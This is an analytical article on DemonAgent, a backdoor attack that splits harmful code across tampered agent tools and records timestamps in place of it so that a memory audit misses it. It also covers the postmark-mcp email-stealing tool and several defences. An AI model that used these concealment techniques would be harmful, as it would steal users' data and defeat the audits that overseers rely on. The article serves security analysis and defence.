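# DemonAgent: a backdoor attack on LLM agents that hides its content and splits it across tools

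## What the attacker is assumed to control

DemonAgent is a backdoor attack on LLM agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses steps and calls tools to finish a task. These tools are functions, such as one that checks a bank balance, and the attacker tampers with several of them. Each altered tool leaves a harmless-looking entry in the agent's running record, and a harmful program comes together only after the tools have run in a set order. *DemonAgent* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls the method the Dynamically Encrypted Multi-Backdoor Implantation Attack and reports that it succeeded in nearly every run, while a check of the record detected none of these attacks.

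Pengyu Zhu, Zhenhong Zhou, Yuanhe Zhang, Shilinlu Yan, Kun Wang and Sen Su wrote the DemonAgent paper. Wang is at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and the other five are at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. They posted a preprint in February 2025. The conference version appeared that November in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing held that year in Suzhou.

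According to DemonAgent's ethics statement, the weakness was reported to the developers of the affected models before publication, and makers of agent software were contacted, including MetaGPT, an open-source framework for building teams of agents. Contacting MetaGPT was probably more useful, since the attack works through tools and agent software and does not change the model itself.

### The agent loop and the record it leaves

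Zhu and colleagues attack ReAct-style agents. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a way of prompting a language model to alternate between reasoning and acting, and many agents now follow this pattern.

Suppose a bank customer asks an agent to pay the electricity bill if the account has enough money. The program writes the request into the agent memory, which is the running text record of the task. The model reads the memory and writes a thought that the balance is needed first. The program calls the balance tool, gets 640 euros, and adds the thought and the result to the memory. On the next pass, the model reads the updated memory and writes that the amount due is needed next, which a second tool returns as 85 euros. A third tool makes the payment and returns a confirmation. The model then writes a thought that marks the task as finished, the loop stops, and the model writes its final answer from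 the full memory.

In symbols, let M₀ be the user's query. At step i the model produces thoughtᵢ from Mᵢ₋₁, a tool produces resultᵢ, and the new memory is

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ ∪ {thoughtᵢ, resultᵢ}.

*ReAct* points out that an agent's actions affect the outside world but its thoughts do not. The memory receives the text that a tool returns and nothing else about what the tool did. If the payment tool had also written to a file or contacted a server, the memory would not show it.

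In a memory audit, a model or a person reads the agent's memory for signs of attack. DemonAgent is designed to get past this check. According to the paper, earlier attacks on agents left their content in the memory in plain view.

### Where a backdoor can sit

A backdoor is hidden harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a condition, the trigger, is met. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, applies this definition to whole runs. A query that normally leads to a benign sequence of steps leads instead to the attacker's behaviour when the trigger appears in the plan, the retrieved data or the tool output.

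An attacker can put a backdoor in the model's weights, in the data an agent looks up, or in the code of the agent's tools. DemonAgent puts its fragments in the tool code. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and an attacker who supplies training data or edits the model can teach it to misbehave when it meets a certain phrase. Many agents also look things up in a collection of documents or past notes, and a poisoned passage there re-enters the model's input every time the agent retrieves it. (Feng and colleagues call this kind of store "memory", but in the DemonAgent paper "memory" means the running record.)

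Tool code is ordinary software, so an attacker can alter it without training anything. Zhu and colleagues describe a deep-learning backdoor as an exploit that someone embeds during training, and their own attack would hardly fit that definition. It is closer to what software engineers call a malicious dependency. A defender who inspects or retrains the model will therefore find nothing wrong with it.

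### The premises one by one

The attacker must get tampered code into more than one tool of the same agent. Zhu and colleagues built a test set, AgentBackdoorEval, that simulates five settings. When they divided each backdoor among tools, the share of altered tools ranged from 10 of 54 in the weather setting (18.5%) to 15 of 22 in banking (68.2%).

Those shares overstate what a single attack needs, because every setting included four or five separate attacks at once. The five settings had 66 altered tools and 23 attacks in total, or about three tools per attack. DemonAgent also tests an undivided version, in which one altered tool holds a complete backdoor.

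**A chosen query.** In DemonAgent's overview of the attack, the attacker submits a query designed to make the agent call the altered tools in sequence. DemonAgent also rewrites some queries in two existing benchmarks, AgentInstruct and ToolBench, to suit the divided attack. An ordinary user might trigger the right sequence by chance, but DemonAgent counts the rarity of such accidents as a strength of the design, so an attacker could not rely on them.

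This considerably narrows the range of likely victims. Someone who runs an agent on a private laptop and types every request is hard to reach this way. A customer-service agent that takes requests from the public and has access to other people's data is much more exposed, since the attacker can pose as a customer. The harm in the experiments fits the second case, because the hidden program wrote the agent's private data to a local file as a safe stand-in for sending it to a malicious website.

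The attacker is assumed to control code that runs after the model forms its final answer. This is the strongest assumption, and it is easy to miss. In the triggering algorithm, this hidden code searches the whole agent memory, recovers the fragments, checks that the tools ran in the required order and executes the assembled program before the user receives the answer.

None of this happens during a tool call, so altered tools alone do not seem to be enough. The attacker needs code in the agent program, or a tool that can leave code behind in the same process. That code must be able to read the full memory, reach a temporary store that the tools have written to, and execute a program. Zhu and colleagues specify what these components do, but their algorithm starts with the components already in the agent.

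The attacker does not train the model, edit its weights or see inside it. The main experiments used GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-14B without modification. According to the paper, the attack requires no knowledge of a model's parameters or gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust the parameters) and depends only on the model's ability to call tools.

### Black-box or white-box

A black-box attacker sees only a system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker can see or change its internals. Zhu and colleagues write that their study focuses on black-box models, but Feng and colleagues list DemonAgent as white-box.

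The two labels probably describe different things. Zhu and colleagues treat the language model as the black box, and in their limitations section they contrast it with white-box models that one could train. Feng and colleagues do not define their label, but it most likely refers to access to the agent system. Their table gives some support to this reading. It also lists AdvAgent, another attack, under tools and environment but labels it black-box, and AdvAgent works through the web pages an agent visits, without access to the agent's code.

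Calling the attack "black-box" is quite misleading, although the term is accurate for the model. A company that rents a model from a large provider may take it to mean that any outsider could attack its agent this way, when an outsider would first have to get code into the company's software.

### A malicious tool in the wild

An attacker who can already run code inside a tool can often do the harm directly, without splitting the attack into fragments or relying on a set order or a special query. The attacker in the best-documented real case did this.

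In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that the npm package postmark-mcp was stealing email. The package was a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools, and it let an assistant send messages through the email service Postmark. Its developer had copied Postmark's own code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server.

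Postmark confirmed the sequence of events and said it had no part in the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, likewise lists version 1.0.16 as the start of the theft.

The extent of the damage is less certain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports 1,643 downloads in total before removal. It also dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's account of a tool that had earned trust over months.

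| Premise | DemonAgent (divided version) | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tool code | About three tools for each attack | One tool |
| Query | Designed by the attacker to produce a set order of calls | Any request to send an email |
| Code after the final answer | Required | Not needed; the theft happened inside the tool call |
| Model weights | Untouched | Untouched |
| Trace in the agent memory | Harmless-looking stand-in values | Ordinary success messages |

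The case meets the assumptions about tampered code and untouched weights, and shows that an attacker can satisfy them with little effort. It does not meet the other assumptions. By the strict definition it was hardly a backdoor, because the malicious version had no trigger and copied every message from the moment someone installed it.

In a memory audit, DemonAgent's disguise gives the attacker no advantage over a tool that quietly does its own harm and returns a normal result, as in the bottom row of the table. One such tool, postmark-mcp, left a clean record with no effort at concealment. The assistant asked it to send an email, and the tool reported success. The usual argument for DemonAgent is that it leaves a clean-looking record, which is true compared with attacks whose content has to pass through the agent memory.

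Even when suspicious steps appear in the record, an attacker can make them look innocent. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a study of malicious agent skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts), notes that an attacker can present reading credentials as authentication setup, or collecting files as context synchronisation.

### When a clean record matters

The disguise could still help the attacker in some situations. A company may use tools whose code it cannot read and rely mainly on the agent's memory to learn what happened. An investigator may arrive after an incident and find only saved transcripts. In either setting, hiding the attack's content matters if the attack has to send that content through the memory.

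Splitting the program across tools may also help it evade code review, since a reviewer who opens one tool would find only a fragment. A tester who runs the tools one at a time would never trigger the attack. Both advantages are plausible, but Zhu and colleagues measured their detection rate by auditing the agent's memory, so it cannot confirm either.

The disguise helps the attacker much less where defenders monitor what software does. The assembled program must still write a file or contact a server, and file and network monitoring can detect that even if the memory looks harmless. Koi found postmark-mcp because the package's behaviour changed between versions. Isolation should also help. If every tool runs in its own process, with no shared storage and no way to plant code in the agent program, the assumption about code running after the final answer no longer holds.

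One attacker could plausibly publish several malicious tools. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 agent skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, with a single actor behind 54.1% of the observed activity. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and found that bad actors often upload many at a time, sometimes the same skill under a new name. Controlling several tools in the same agent would be harder, because a victim would have to install a matching set. The attacker would then also need a way to send that agent a query.

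Attackers seem to have little reason to go to that trouble at present. *MalSkillBench* collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and judged most of them to be familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting, with standard malicious-package payloads such as credential theft and data exfiltration. Attackers could have more reason if memory audits became routine and the simpler attacks stopped working, although auditing memory alone would not have stopped postmark-mcp.

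## How the backdoor is hidden, divided and reassembled

DemonAgent combines two techniques. Dynamic encryption records a timestamp in the agent's memory instead of the attack's content, which defeats a memory audit. Tiered implantation divides the harmful program among several tools. This mainly makes the attack less likely to go off by accident, though the paper's formula overestimates the reduction.

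### A timestamp in place of the content

When an agent calls a tampered tool, the tool does its normal job and returns a normal result. It also writes a timestamp into the agent's memory and stores its piece of the harmful program in a temporary table, paired with that timestamp. Zhu and colleagues call this the Dynamic Encryption Mechanism (DEM). It is dynamic because the same tool records a different timestamp on every run.

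The paper includes a record of an attacked banking agent that applied for a loan, checked a balance, requested a statement and viewed an activity report. All four results look ordinary. Between them are three extra entries that each look like a request for the time followed by an answer.

An attentive auditor could notice the timestamp in the printed example, because every tool result should follow a thought in which the model requests it, and none of the thoughts contains a request for the time. A simple program could check for this by matching each memory entry to a thought, but it would raise false alarms wherever the agent software adds its own timestamps. Even a correct alarm would show only that something had written to the memory, not what the timestamp stood for.

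Each timestamp has a recognisable prefix so that the code that later collects the timestamps can find them. A defender who has found one tampered tool can therefore search old transcripts for the same prefix. The prefix in the printed example looks like an ordinary request, so the search would probably return harmless entries too.

### Why this is not encryption

Most of the definitions in *encryption*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describe turning readable plaintext into ciphertext, several of them with an algorithm and a key. The ciphertext depends on the plaintext, which anyone with the right key can recover by decryption.

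Zhu and colleagues write DemonAgent's recorded value as cₑ = f(c_b), as if they computed it from the backdoor code c_b, but they define cₑ as the time at which the encoding happens. This timestamp does not depend on the code, so the same fragment recorded twice gets two different timestamps, and there is no key.

The payment industry calls this tokenization, which is a better name. A shop can keep a substitute value, or token, in its records instead of a customer's card number. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Tokenization Product Security Guidelines* (2015) describe one class of token that has no mathematical relationship to the card number and can be traced back to it only through a lookup table. A thief who steals the shop's records but not the table learns no card numbers. The auditor in DemonAgent likewise sees the substitute values but not the table, and so can't recover the hidden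 content.

An auditor, however capable, cannot recover the content from the record alone, because the timestamp that stands for the program shows only when a tool ran. A reversible text encoding such as base64, which the paper tests for comparison, would leave the whole program in the record for anyone to decode.

A defender who has the table can read the content directly, because the table stores it as it is. But the defender has to obtain it during the run, because the attack destroys the table when the run ends. Feng and colleagues class DemonAgent as "session-persistent", which fits a table that lasts only for the session. The tampered tools outlast the session, however, and each still has its fragment in its code. Deleting the table removes only the link between each timestamp and its fragment.

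### Fragments that must run in order

A single call to a tampered tool can trigger the undivided version of the attack. Multi-Backdoor Tiered Implantation (MBTI) divides the program into fragments and puts each in a different tool. Every call to one of these tools adds a timestamp to the memory and a row to the table.

Suppose an attacker splits a backdoor between a banking agent's balance and payment tools. If a customer only asks for a balance, one fragment enters the table and the attack doesn't run. If the agent makes a payment and then checks the balance, both fragments are in the table but in the wrong order, so the attack still doesn't run. If the agent checks the balance, looks up a bill and then pays, the attack runs. The bill lookup makes no difference because the order check ignores tools that aren't part of the attack.

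Zhu and colleagues call this cumulative triggering. The hidden code first confirms that the first and last fragments are there, and then checks each link in the chain. In symbols, with m fragments, the program runs only if

p₁,₂ × p₂,₃ × … × pₘ₋₁,ₘ = 1,

where each p is 1 if the agent called those two tampered tools in the required order and 0 if it did not. One wrong link makes the whole product zero, and the code then discards the fragments.

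### How often it would go off by accident

Zhu and colleagues measure the benefit of dividing the backdoor with the harmless path ratio, the share of possible tool sequences that do not trigger the attack. They count every sequence in which an agent could call one or more of its tools, using each at most once. With five tools, there are 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325 such sequences.

If one tool holds the whole backdoor, a sequence is harmless only if it avoids that tool. The other four tools allow 64 sequences (4 + 12 + 24 + 24), or 19.7% of the total.

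Now split the same backdoor over two tools, A and B, with A required to run before B. For a general case, the paper gives the number of harmful sequences as

x × Σ (j + i)! / i!, summed over j from 0 to n − m,

where n is the number of tools, m the number of tampered tools, x the number of backdoors, i the number of fragments in each, and j the number of other tools that the agent calls. In this example n = 5, m = 2, x = 1 and i = 2. The formula gives 76 harmful sequences, which leaves 249 harmless (76.6%).

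A direct count gives a different answer. A, B and one other tool can run in six orders, and A comes before B in three of them, which is the 3 in the formula. But the formula leaves out the choice of the other tool. It could be any of the remaining three, so there are nine such sequences.

| Other tools called | Harmful orders for one choice of tools (printed formula) | Ways to choose the other tools | Harmful sequences (direct count) |
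|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 76 | | 106 |

With 106 harmful sequences, the remaining 219 (67.4% of the total) are harmless. The formula is the same in the conference paper and in Zhu and colleagues' earlier preprint.

This error makes the method look better than it is, but the conclusion holds because the improvement from 19.7% to 67.4% is still large. The paper also finds that more fragments make accidents rarer. The direct count is consistent with this, since 296 sequences (91.1%) are harmless with three fragments in three of the five tools.

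The formula is more seriously wrong when there are several backdoors. According to the paper, the harmless ratio under MBTI approaches 100% as the number of backdoors grows, but adding backdoors should not make an agent safer. The ratio rises because the formula lets only untampered tools appear alongside a backdoor's fragments, so it counts fewer harmful sequences as backdoors use up those tools.

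With five tools and two backdoors of two fragments each, the formula gives 8 harmful sequences and a harmless ratio of 97.5%. By direct count, 176 sequences trigger at least one backdoor and 149 are harmless (45.8%). This assumes that the two backdoors do not interfere with each other, which the paper does not make entirely clear. If a fragment of one backdoor falling between the two fragments of the other would break the chain, 217 sequences are harmless (66.8%). In either case, the second backdoor does not raise the ratio above the 67.4% for a single one.

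These percentages treat the 325 sequences as equally likely, but agents don't choose tools at random when answering real queries. Nearly three quarters of the sequences use four or five tools, while many everyday requests need only one or two. Of the 25 sequences with at most two tools, only one triggers the divided backdoor. Some orders are also much more likely than others. An agent that pays bills will usually check the balance first, so ordinary customers could routinely trigger a backdoor split across those two tools. The count also excludes repeated calls, which agents sometimes make after a call fails.

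The ratio matters even less when someone triggers the attack on purpose, because the attacker designs the query. In one medical example from AgentBackdoorEval, the user makes four requests in the order the four tampered tools must run.

Dividing the backdoor also has a disadvantage for the attacker that the ratio does not measure. A tampered tool writes its timestamp whenever the agent calls it, even if the chain is not completed. With the undivided backdoor, 261 of the 325 sequences pass through the tampered tool. When the backdoor is split across two tools, 310 pass through at least one of them, and in 204 of those the attack does not run. Ordinary users' transcripts could therefore contain unexplained timestamps long before any attack succeeds.

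### What remains outside the record

The agent memory is the only place where the attack disguises its content. A defender who can look elsewhere has four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | When a defender can examine it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of the tampered tools | At any time | The fragments, and code that writes to the agent memory |
| Lookup table | Only during the run | The fragments recorded so far, each with its timestamp |
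| Code that joins the fragments | At any time | A search of the memory, followed by running the assembled program |
| File or network action | As it happens, or later in system logs | The harmful act itself |

A reviewer can become suspicious of a tool without having every fragment. In the paper's example, a tool for requesting prescriptions also contains a piece of an unrelated program, stored as text, and writes to the agent's memory, with no obvious reason to do either.

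The joining code is probably the best place to look for the backdoor. Every backdoor in the agent depends on it, including the undivided ones, so removing it makes all the fragments inert. It is also unusual because it executes text assembled during the run as a program. Coding agents do this routinely, but a banking assistant should rarely need to.

A company that cannot read its tools' code can still monitor what the software does on the company's machines. A program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, whenever it opens a file or a network connection, and the company can log these calls independently of the agent. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks processes and files for this purpose because application traces may miss what dynamically generated scripts do. DemonAgent's assembled program is more or less such a script.

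*AgentSpy* (2026) presents a tool that records the system calls and network traffic of an agent and every process the agent runs. Its security rules prohibit acts such as reading private keys, and the tool can report a violation from a single system call.

Whether anyone would notice DemonAgent's program this way depends on the rules. In the DemonAgent experiments, the hidden program wrote to an ordinary local file, which a rule about private keys would not catch. *AgentSight* (2025) explains that tools that log system calls fully record what a program does but not what the agent was trying to do, so they cannot tell a benign task from a malicious one. Tools that trace the agent's reasoning show what it was trying to do but not what the program does.

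Comparing the agent memory with the system log looks like the most promising check against this attack. The memory records a balance query and a payment, while the system log contains a file write or a connection that doesn't correspond to either, and DemonAgent's disguise doesn't remove that mismatch.

*AgentLoupe* (2026) points out that system monitoring that traces only the agent and the processes it starts will miss an action that the operating system's scheduler carries out long after the agent has exited. This should matter less for DemonAgent as Zhu and colleagues describe it, because the assembled program runs while the agent is still active, before the user receives the answer.

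## What the reported success and detection rates measured

Zhu and colleagues report 100% attack success and 0% detection for every task and model in their main experiments. The attack succeeds almost automatically once an agent calls the altered tools in order, so the detection rate is more informative. But that rate comes from a single auditor that read only the agent's memory, under instructions that may have led it to treat the timestamps as harmless.

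### The three metrics

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered runs in which the harmful action happens. Zhu and colleagues took this definition from *BadAgent* (2024), an earlier attack on agents. They measured success by checking whether the hidden program had written its local file.

The detection rate (DR) is the share of attacked runs that the memory audit flags. Normal performance (NP) is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task, in the judgement of human reviewers and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. All three are simple averages:

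rate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N,

where N is the number of runs and yᵢ is 1 if run i counts as a success, a detection or a completed task, and 0 if it does not.

Neither DR nor NP includes runs without an attack. An auditor that flagged every transcript would therefore have a perfect DR despite being useless. When an agent fails a task during an attack, readers cannot tell from NP whether the attack or the model caused the failure. *BadAgent*, whose Follow Step Ratio inspired NP, also reports its metrics on clean test data.

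### Agents, tasks and results

The agents ran on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-14B. Two of the three task sets, AgentInstruct and ToolBench, already existed. AgentInstruct covers six kinds of task, including household chores in a text game, database queries and online shopping. ToolBench is a large collection of tasks that need many different tools, and the experiments used three groups of these tasks.

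The third set, AgentBackdoorEval, covers banking, e-commerce, medicine, social media and weather. A GPT model generated the requests and the tools in batches, and the researchers then screened and adjusted the tools by hand. The tools only imitate real services, so a blood pressure tool returns an invented reading. Each setting has 18 to 22 undivided backdoors but only four or five divided ones.

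The main results cover all 84 combinations of 14 kinds of task, three models and two versions of the attack. The last row of the table comes from an extra test on Athene-V2-Agent, a version of Qwen2.5-72B that the company Nexusflow trained for agent work.

| Tests | ASR | DR | NP, undivided backdoor | NP, divided backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentInstruct, three models | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
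| ToolBench, three models | 100% | 0% | 70% to 100% | 100% |
| AgentBackdoorEval, three models | 100% | 0% | 80% to 100% | 100% |
| AgentInstruct, Athene-V2-Agent | 100% | 0% | 91.67% | 100% |

GPT-4 completed every task. On ToolBench with the undivided backdoor, the completion rate fell to 87.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 70% for Qwen2.5-14B. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' limited ability, and say the attack still worked because the models used the tools correctly.

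The same models completed everything once the backdoor was split, most likely because the queries had been rewritten. A request that lists its steps in order is probably easier to complete. Limited ability does not explain the difference, since splitting a hidden program should not make a model more capable.

### Why success was nearly certain

The model's part in the attack ends once it has called the altered tools. Ordinary software then carries out the remaining steps the same way every time. The model never has to read or obey a malicious instruction, so its safety training gives it no reason to refuse.

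The tool calls are the only uncertain step, and the attacker's query removes most of that uncertainty. An attack success rate (ASR) of 100% therefore shows mainly that capable models can carry out a short list of requests in order, which was hardly in doubt by 2025. The undivided version is even easier because it needs only one call to one tool.

ASR counts only runs in which the trigger is present, but Zhu and colleagues do not specify whether the trigger is the attacker's query or the completed sequence of tool calls. If it is the sequence, runs in which the model skipped a tool would be excluded, and the reported 100% would be true almost by definition.

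Zhu and colleagues also tried AgentLM, an older agent model, but it completed just 5.83% of the AgentInstruct tasks. They judged it unsuitable for evaluating advanced attacks and reported no ASR for it. Leaving it out was reasonable because few people would deploy such an agent, but it means the 100% ASR applies to models already known to handle tools well. Feng and colleagues later found that DemonAgent's success rates varied widely by task and model.

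ASR also leaves out the difficulty of planting the attacker's code, which was already in place when the experiments began.

### What the auditor could see

GPT-4o performed the audit, with human reviewers as a second stage. Zhu and colleagues base the audit on *TrustAgent* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2024), but the two differ considerably. In TrustAgent, a GPT-4 inspector compares each planned action with relevant safety rules before the agent carries it out, and can send the action back for revision. Hua and colleagues built it on the premise that checks during planning work better than checks after execution.

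The DemonAgent auditor had no list of safety rules and read the memory after the task had ended, when the hidden program had already run. Even a correct alarm would have come too late to prevent the harm. An earlier check would probably not have helped much, because every action the model planned was ordinary, such as viewing a balance.

The auditor was told to look for suspicious code, unexpected symbols and text that seemed out of place, and to treat reasonable concerns as potential problems. But it was also told twice that all tool calls and results were fictitious, and its instructions described the execution logic as free of problems.

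Mentioning that the tool results were fictitious was reasonable, because the auditor might otherwise have flagged harmless oddities in the invented data. The assurance about execution logic is harder to defend. The unrequested time entries are a flaw in the logic of the record, and the assurance could lead the auditor to overlook them.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the human reviewers re-examined the issues that GPT-4o had flagged. The reviewers could therefore withdraw an alarm but could not catch anything GPT-4o had missed. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many alarms were withdrawn, so GPT-4o's result before the human review may or may not have been 0%.

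### The test with unencoded content

A separate test provides good evidence against the complaint that the auditor was too lenient. Zhu and colleagues changed only how the tools recorded the backdoor. The same audit detected 100% of the attacks when the tools wrote the code of an undivided backdoor into memory unencoded, a moderate share when they used base64 encoding, and none when they used timestamps.

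This result is the paper's best evidence that the disguise works, because it shows that the auditor didn't simply approve everything. Splitting the backdoor also lowered detection for the plain and base64 versions, so a fragment of code seems to look less suspicious than a whole program.

The test does not show whether the instructions helped the timestamps escape detection. Program code in the middle of a bank transcript is easy to spot, so an auditor could catch all of it even when told to trust the execution logic. Repeating the timestamp test without that instruction, or with a second model as auditor, would have answered the question with little effort. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its failure to notice the entries is weak evidence about whether current models would miss them.

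The unencoded version is also an odd baseline, because a malicious tool like postmark-mcp writes nothing extra into the memory. The test shows only that a timestamp is harder to detect than exposed code.

### The comparison with other attacks

Zhu and colleagues also compare DemonAgent with BadAgent, Foot-in-the-Door and AdvWeb, but they plot the results without giving exact figures in the text. They describe BadAgent and Foot-in-the-Door as having fairly high success rates but also high detection rates, and AdvWeb as having a high success rate and a significant detection rate.

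These attacks reach the agent in very different ways. BadAgent trains the model to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), its success rate exceeded 85% across the reported configurations, and its main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data. Foot-in-the-Door, which Nakash, Kour and colleagues introduced in *Breaking ReAct Agents* (2024), plants instructions in material the agent reads. It begins with a harmless request, such as a simple calculation, which makes the agent more likely to carry out a malicious one afterwards. AdvWeb targets web-browsing agents.

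The three attacks compared with DemonAgent all have to steer the model into taking a harmful action, which then appears in the memory. DemonAgent does its harm in code outside the memory, so a memory audit was likely to detect it less often. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which attack a defender should worry about more. An attacker who can only edit a web page also cannot use DemonAgent.

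### How much zero detections can show

Zhu and colleagues do not report how many runs each percentage is based on. If each backdoor in the divided version ran once per model on AgentBackdoorEval, every percentage for a single setting and model is based on four or five runs.

Zero detections in so few runs is compatible with quite a high true rate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and the same reasoning applies here. Let p be the true chance that the audit detects an attack. If the runs are independent, the chance of n misses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

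(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five runs this gives 1 − 0.549 = 0.451, or about 45%. For 20 runs, roughly the number of undivided backdoors in one setting, it gives 1 − 0.861 = 0.139, or about 14%.

| Runs without a detection | Highest true detection rate still compatible (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 23 (all divided backdoors in AgentBackdoorEval) | 12% |
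| 100 | 3% |

The usual error bar would hide this uncertainty. Its width depends on √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate, so it is zero whenever that rate is 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that this zero-width interval wrongly suggests certainty.

Several of the NP figures elsewhere may come from small samples. On ToolBench, 87.5% fits seven tasks out of eight and 71.4% fits five out of seven. In the second ToolBench group, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.9% and Qwen2.5-14B scored 70%. A single set would need at least 90 tasks to produce both scores, so either that group was fairly large or the two models had different numbers of runs. AgentLM's 5.83% suggests a larger sample, since a single proportion would need at least 103 runs to produce it.

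The 45% limit is too high as an estimate of this auditor's detection rate. The disguise is the same in every setting, and the audit missed it every time across five settings and three models. If the true rate were near 45% in every setting, the audit would almost certainly have detected some of the backdoors. The 12% limit for all 23 backdoors is only a rough guide, because Bowyer and colleagues caution against treating different sub-tasks as one uniform sample. The detection rate for this auditor, with these instructions, is probably low. More runs of the same test would narrow the range but wouldn't show how a different auditor would do.

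By the same arithmetic, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. But a rate that low is implausible, because little can go wrong once the agent has called the tools.

### Shuffling the memory

Besides the memory audit, the paper tests two defences that scramble the agent's memory. Shuffle puts the sentence-level steps in random order, which should break the required sequence. Shuffle++ mixes up all the words, which also destroys the timestamps.

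| Defence | AgentBackdoorEval | AgentInstruct | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ASR 100%, NP 100% | ASR 100%, NP 100% | ASR 100%, NP 100% |
| Shuffle | ASR 4.0%, NP 12.0% | ASR 9.1%, NP 41.7% | ASR 0%, NP 33.3% |
| Shuffle++ | ASR 0%, NP 0% | ASR 0%, NP 0% | ASR 0%, NP 0% |

Both defences stop nearly all the attacks, but they also ruin the agent's ability to do tasks. This is expected, since the model relies on its memory to know what it has already done. If all the words in its memory are out of order, an agent cannot complete any task, so the zeros for Shuffle++ don't show whether it blocks the attack in a working agent.

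Much of Shuffle's apparent protection may have the same cause. The divided backdoors in AgentBackdoorEval use about three tools each, and three fragments in random order fall into the right order one time in six, or about 17%. The reported ASR was 4.0%. Many agents may have broken down before calling all the tools, and the shuffling may also have separated timestamps from the prefixes that mark them. The sample may also be so small that the gap is due to chance, since 4.0% fits one success in 25.

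The two methods come from *BadChain* (2024), which describes a different attack that hides its backdoor in the worked examples a user places in a prompt. Its version of Shuffle reorders the reasoning in those examples, not a live record that the model needs to finish its work. With GPT-4 on a set of school maths problems, Shuffle cut the attack's success from 97.0% to 37.7%, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 91.2% to 83.6%. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) found that shuffling reasoning steps to counter another agent backdoor left normal performance roughly unchanged, at 29.46% before and 33.17% after. However, *Critical-CoT* (2026) calls both methods impractical as general defences because they harm performance on clean inputs.

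The DemonAgent attack depends on the order of the memory only after the model has formed its final answer. A defender could in principle shuffle the memory at that point without disrupting the task, but a defender with that access would do better to remove the attacker's joining code.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that finding a defence that preserves the agent's functions remains an open challenge. Their experiments support this only for defences that work on the memory. They did not test source-code review, isolation of the tools from one another, or limits on network access. They also did not restrict which files the agent's process could write, although the only harmful action they measured was writing a file.

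## Independent results and the place of DemonAgent in agent backdoor research

In 2026 Feng and colleagues tested DemonAgent in their BackdoorAgent benchmark and found success rates between 0% and 95.40%, depending on the task and the model, compared with the 100% reported in the original experiments. The two results probably measure different things, because the benchmark counts changes in the agent's behaviour and the original counts whether a hidden program ran. Researchers have tested almost no defences against DemonAgent, but limits on which files and servers the agent's software can reach look the most promising.

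### Earlier attacks on agents

In 2024 Wenkai Yang and colleagues published *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, an early study of such attacks. They pointed out that an attacker has more options against an agent than against a plain language model. The trigger can be in the user's query or in an observation, which is text the agent gets back from its environment. The harm can also occur in an intermediate step while the final answer stays correct. For example, an agent might always use the attacker's preferred translation service and still return a good translation. Yang and colleagues tried these attacks on web shopping and tool use, and existing defences for text models did not easily stop them.

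Other attacks alter different parts of the agent's system or surroundings. BadAgent changes the model's weights, AgentPoison changes the data an agent looks up, and AdvAgent (first called AdvWeb) changes the content of web pages.

DemonAgent instead targets the code of the tools and aims to leave a clean record. Some later descriptions do not reflect this difference. For example, *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of threats to agents, presents DemonAgent as a way to manipulate an agent's decision-making without setting off alarms. That description fits BadAgent better, since DemonAgent does its harm outside the model's decisions.

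### What BackdoorAgent found

BackdoorAgent puts seven attacks in one framework and groups them by the part of the agent they alter. BadChain and BadAgent affect planning, while PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison affect stored data. AdvAgent and DemonAgent count as tool attacks.

The attacker's goal depends on the task. The attacker wants a question-answering agent to give a particular wrong answer, and a coding agent to do something destructive, such as deleting a database. For a web agent, the goal is to make it buy the wrong item, and for a driving agent, to make it do something unsafe, such as stopping suddenly. The benchmark counts a run towards the attack success rate (ASR) if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

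| Task | DemonAgent ASR, GPT-5.2 | DemonAgent ASR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Range across all models | Median | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.84% | 4.76% | 3.27% to 17.37% | 7.05% | 13 |
| Question answering | 15.37% | 13.41% | 8.75% to 26.52% | 15.37% | 13 |
| Driving | 80.48% | 50.37% | 10.53% to 85.31% | 61.92% | 13 |
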